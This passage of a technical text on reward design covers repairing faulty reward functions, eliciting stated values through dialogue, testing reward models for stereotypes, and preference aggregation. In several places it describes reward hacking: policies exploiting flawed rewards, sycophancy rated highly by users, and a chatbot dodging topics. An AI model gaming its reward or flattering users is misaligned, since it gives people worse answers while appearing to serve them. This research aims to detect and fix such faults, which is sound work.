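### Judging the trained policy and repairing the reward

The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements after training has changed the policy. In the chatbot example, the reward model agrees with people on 99% of the original pairs but only 30% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.5. Twenty new comparisons would reveal a fault that appeared in only about 1% of the original ones. Christiano and colleagues similarly collected judgements on new clips throughout training, which prevented the endless rallies in Pong.

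Engineers can also look for faults in a reward before training by editing answers in ways that a policy might learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Engineers could have used these two results to predict much of what training did.

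Once an engineer knows that a reward function is faulty, preferences can help repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the designed reward function and learns a correction to add to it. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask for preferences between its trajectories and those of a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few human examples.
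3. Update the correction to fit all the preferences so far, then repeat.

A wrong ranking doesn't show whether the better trajectory scored too low or the worse one too high. PBRR assumes at first that the worse one scored too high, since that mistake leads to reward hacking. It also avoids changing rewards on pairs that the original function ranked correctly. It relaxes both assumptions over the rounds, in case they are wrong.

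The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose reward functions had known faults. In one, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block others from merging onto a motorway. In another, a reward function for insulin treatment put low costs ahead of the patient's health. After two corrections, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch with the same number of preferences. The final policy outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks, so the reference policy can perform poorly as long as it is different enough to reveal what is wrong with the reward function.

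Once the policy stops changing, it is also guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy if the preferences contain no errors, cover every relevant pair of trajectories and reflect regret, and if the repaired reward function fits all of them. The policy could still be far from the best.

A program generated all the preferences in these experiments from the true reward function, with some random error. Real people might be less consistent, or might miss the fault that matters. New judgements collected at one stage of training also do not cover behaviour that may appear only in a longer run. When the researchers trained new policies for longer on the repaired reward functions, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse.

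## From preferences to stated values

The users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might well have said, if asked, that a chatbot should be honest with them. Ranking the same replies by their ratings and by that stated value would give different results. An engineer who wants a reward function to match people's values therefore has to decide how much to trust each.

### When choices contradict a stated value

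Suppose a person is judging how a farming robot treats its neighbours. Any of these could pass for "what the person wants":

- **A choice:** the person picks one clip over another on one occasion.
- **A standing preference:** they would pick the same kind of behaviour on most occasions.
- **A stated value:** they say that the robot "should be respectful".
- **A reflective value:** what they would still mean by "respectful" after seeing more cases and considering objections.

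Trajectory comparisons record people's preferences, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without giving a reason. The reason matters when people judge new cases. If one person prefers a clip because the robot was polite and another because it was fast, they give the same answer but will disagree about a fast, rude robot.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) studies respect using a simple game. Four agents each own an orchard on a six-by-six grid, and people judge whether one of them behaves respectfully as it collects apples and garbage. Suppose a person says that respect means staying in your own orchard. They then watch one clip in which the agent does so and another in which it enters a neighbour's orchard, picks up some garbage and goes home without taking any apples,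 and they prefer the second.

The engineer could respond in three ways:

- **Correct the choice.** This makes sense if the person didn't notice that the agent had crossed the boundary.
- **Revise the statement.** The person may realise that they object to taking apples, not to visiting.
- **Keep both as evidence.** The person may think the visit was slightly disrespectful but worth it for a tidier orchard. The engineer can then score respect and tidiness separately.

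When a person's choices contradict their stated rule, an engineer who always corrects the choices can never discover that the rule was badly worded, and one who always revises the rule ends up with a summary of the choices, including any bad ones. The obvious remedy is to show the person the contradiction and ask about it, but their explanation can also be wrong. In Wu's experiment, people readily justified choices they had not made.

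### Defining a value through dialogue

The method that Blair and colleagues tested builds this kind of questioning into the design of a reward function:

1. A program groups recorded trajectories by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person explains in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up garbage.
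3. The person responds to these suggestions and can explain the clips again if their view has changed.
4. Using the whole conversation, the language model estimates how likely the person is to call each new trajectory respectful. The program asks about the one it is least sure of.
5. The finished reward model gives 1 to a trajectory it classes as respectful and 0 to any other. It therefore can't rank two respectful trajectories.

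In one study, 21 people used the system to define respect. In another, nine people used it for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. Everyone then labelled 50 cases, 20 of which formed the test set.

| | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue method | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without the reflective exchange | 59% | 53% |
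| Small neural network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The figures for respect are *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on respectful cases with the accuracy on disrespectful ones, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%.

The reflective exchange helped in both studies, although the evidence from the nine people is weak (p = 0.05). The comparison was also biased towards the full method, because people labelled the test cases after the dialogue and the version without the exchange had no record of it. If the dialogue changed someone's mind, that version was bound to do worse.

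The dialogue needed only four to six example trajectories per person, but it took an average of 16 minutes for respect and 18 for driving. At the participants' average pace, labelling 30 cases would take about eight minutes for respect and seven for driving. For driving, the ordinary network was both faster and more accurate. Today's language models are much stronger than those in the studies, so the dialogue method might now do better.

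The benefit seems greatest when people mean different things by the same word. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same studies, lists 12 features that participants used to judge respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set of features.

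Some features depended on what had happened earlier, such as whether a neighbour had trespassed first. An ordinary step-by-step reward can't express these unless the state includes the relevant history. The language model could account for them because it read the whole trajectory.

Several participants began with a simple rule about boundaries and refined it after seeing cases that challenged it. This suggests that people can work out a value partly by judging examples. But the language model's suggestions influenced some participants. The researchers did not check whether participants would hold the same views a week later, or train any agents on the resulting rewards.

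### A separate reward for each value

A person may also hold several values that conflict. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward function for each value, then the weights a person puts on them. In their example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability, and gives efficiency twice the weight:

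| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The driver says that efficiency matters more than sustainability, yet takes the slower motorway. The statement and the choice are consistent because the motorway's advantage in sustainability is large enough to outweigh the lost time. The driver would take the city route only if efficiency had more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. When a choice seems to contradict a stated value, an engineer should therefore check for a trade-off like this before correcting either one.

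The weights also depend on the units. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours would multiply every efficiency score by 60, so "twice as important" has no definite meaning until someone sets the scale.

The method learns what each value means from comparisons that record how much better one trajectory is than another on that value. Recording only which trajectory is better would not be enough, because the method combines the rewards for the different values in a weighted sum, where their sizes matter. It then adjusts the weights until the best policy under them matches the person's observed behaviour.

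Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this only on simulated agents. In a firefighting task with two values, the program recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. On a map of Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the agents' routes but not always their weights. For an agent with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tended to save fuel, so different weights could explain the same routes. The error would start to matter if fast roads no longer tended to save fuel, for example because the cars became electric.

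The method assumes that people share roughly the same understanding of each value and differ only in how they weight the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to groups. It keeps one shared meaning for each value but uses several sets of weights, and assigns each person to one set. Shared meanings are plausible for fuel use or travel time but much less so for respect, given how differently people judged the same orchard clips.

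### Which features raise a reward model's score

Engineers can also start from stated values when they examine an existing reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the public dataset intended to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, marked each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the *target* features, and the other 17 were *spoiler* features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression:

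reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of the imprints of the features present + error

A feature's *imprint* is how many points it adds to the reward when the other marked features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewards after training ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so harmlessness had a substantial effect, but eloquence still raised the reward.

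The reward model's agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%. It gave the rejected text a higher score in the other 26% of pairs, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before this training.

Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human labels. On the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, excluding pairs where it found no difference in the target features. On pairs that the reward model got right both times, it agreed 86% of the time. This fits Wu's finding that new crowd workers often disagreed with HH-RLHF labels. But the two models may also both apply a narrower standard of harmlessness than people do.

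A regression can't prove that a feature causes a higher reward, so Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite some texts in a different style. Agreement fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 12% or 13% when the preferred text became less positive or the rejected text became more positive. So the reward model was somewhat sensitive to positivity, which was not a listed goal.

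Later tests check for such biases directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for seven superficial ones, including length, sycophancy and an authoritative tone. It also uses real votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted reply.

### Testing reward models for stereotypes

Some values hardly appear in ordinary benchmarks. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, including dedicated reward models and language models trained directly on preferences. One test used StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts, each with one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The standard is a stated value, that a reward model should not favour stereotypes, rather than a record of which continuation people chose.

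The paper reports log-odds, which convert to these percentages for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the most downloaded reward models:

| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. With so few pairs, the result for religion could be chance. The same problem was common among the 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, twelve favoured occupational ones, and none favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven opposed them.

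A reward model can also look unbiased on one test and biased on another. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 treated sentences almost equally when they differed only in the gender of a pronoun, but on StereoSet it scored the gender stereotype higher in 67% of pairs.

Across 24 models, scores on RewardBench, the general benchmark, correlated strongly with accuracy on the tests of safety, morality and ethics (0.80). They correlated less strongly with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56), and had no statistically significant correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). The correlation for racial stereotypes seems to come mostly from differences between families of models, since it disappeared within families.

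Penalising stereotypes can have a drawback. When a stereotypical but coherent sentence was paired with an irrelevant one, four of the five reward models studied most closely scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 87–95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. A chatbot trained to maximise InternLM2-7B-Reward's score could learn to avoid stereotypes by changing the subject.

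But that result depended on the prompt. When the researchers explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the 56% fell to about 13%. In a test of everyday moral judgement, a clearer prompt raised one reward model's accuracy from 39% to 99.6%. An engineer should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a reward model lacks a value. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any policies on these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is untested.

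### When people want different things

Most datasets combine several people's judgements into one label. If seven people in ten always call a visit to a neighbour's orchard disrespectful and the other three always call it respectful, a reward function can match every majority label while disagreeing with the minority every time.

Adding more raters leaves this minority outvoted. Repeated questions, like those in *RobotEQ 3.0*, can help distinguish a minority view from carelessness. Reporting agreement for each person or group, not just the average, then shows whose values the reward function leaves out.

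The study of respect gives some evidence that pooling people's labels can hide real differences between them. A network trained on 30 labels from one person predicted that person's other labels better than chance, but a network trained on all 630 labels did not. Class imbalance may also have contributed, because a network that learns to give the most common answer scores 50%. For the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, pooling did little harm. When the networks used images as input, pooling raised accuracy from 67% to 77%.

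Majority labels can even be impossible for a reward function to match. Suppose three people share a self-driving car and rank three routes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Motorway | City | Coast |
| Ben | City | Coast | Motorway |
| Chloe | Coast | Motorway | City |

Ana and Chloe prefer the motorway to the city. Ana and Ben prefer the city to the coast. Ben and Chloe prefer the coast to the motorway. Each majority is two to one, so a reward function that matched them all would need

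motorway > city > coast > motorway

No reward function can do this, just as none can match one person's circular preferences. But Ana, Ben and Chloe are each consistent, and a separate reward function could fully match each person's preferences.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, some reward function matches every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. With three options and a random mix of rankings in the population, cycles occurred about 6% of the time. The paper also proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of possible replies grows.

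This second proof assumes that people draw their rankings independently from a particular random model, in which no reply is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Real people's preferences may be more alike. A cycle may also be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, three replies form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth reply to each of them, so a reward function can still rank the fourth reply first. Under the random model, though, such a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of replies grows.

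One response to a cycle is to choose at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for lotteries based on how options fare against each other in majority votes. In the example, the car would take each route a third of the time, and no single route would beat this lottery on average. That may be fair for routes, but few people would want a chatbot to choose medical advice at random.

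Another response is to consider how much each person cares. If the coast road makes Ana ill and the others barely mind which way they go, the motorway may be the best choice even though Ben and Chloe prefer the coast. A reward function that ranks the motorway first then contradicts the majority for a good reason. But someone has to decide how to compare Ana's discomfort with the others' enjoyment, and votes between pairs of routes don't contain that information. Using a separate reward function for each person at least makes the decision visible. For example, a group could choose to maximise the average or to protect whoever does worst.

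### Preferences as a target and as evidence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for broadly capable AI systems, even if the preferences come from one person and contain no errors. Its main objections are:

- **Some values have no common scale.** A person may have to choose between political freedom with a risk of poverty and material security without freedom. They may have no preference either way, yet not consider the options equally good. A single reward would force a ranking.
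- **Preferences change.** People learn and reflect, but they also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that satisfies current preferences could end up changing them for the worse.
- **Preferences can be unacceptable.** A person may consistently want something that harms others.
- **Adding up preferences may not add up to what is good.** The total can differ from people's welfare, or from what they would accept as fair.

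*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, rather than aim to satisfy human preferences. It also proposes that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A sycophantic chatbot would fail the standards of a good assistant even if its users rated it highly.

This still requires human judgements. A standard such as "be respectful" is too vague to test until people apply it to particular cases, and those who negotiate it may disagree just as Ana, Ben and Chloe do. The paper acknowledges that formal theories of moral reasoning must ultimately be checked against human judgement. It also accepts the use of reward functions for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

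When a person disagrees with a reward function, an engineer who treats preferences as the target concludes that the function is wrong and adjusts it, while one who treats them as evidence first asks why the person chose as they did. The wording of the question also matters, because the answer to "Which do you prefer?" mixes every consideration together, while the answer to "Which is more respectful?" tests one value. Asking both can show where that value conflicts with others.

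Comparing a parked car with a crashed one needs less care because the choice, the stated value and the reflective value all agree. A reward function that ranks the crash higher is wrong by all three standards.
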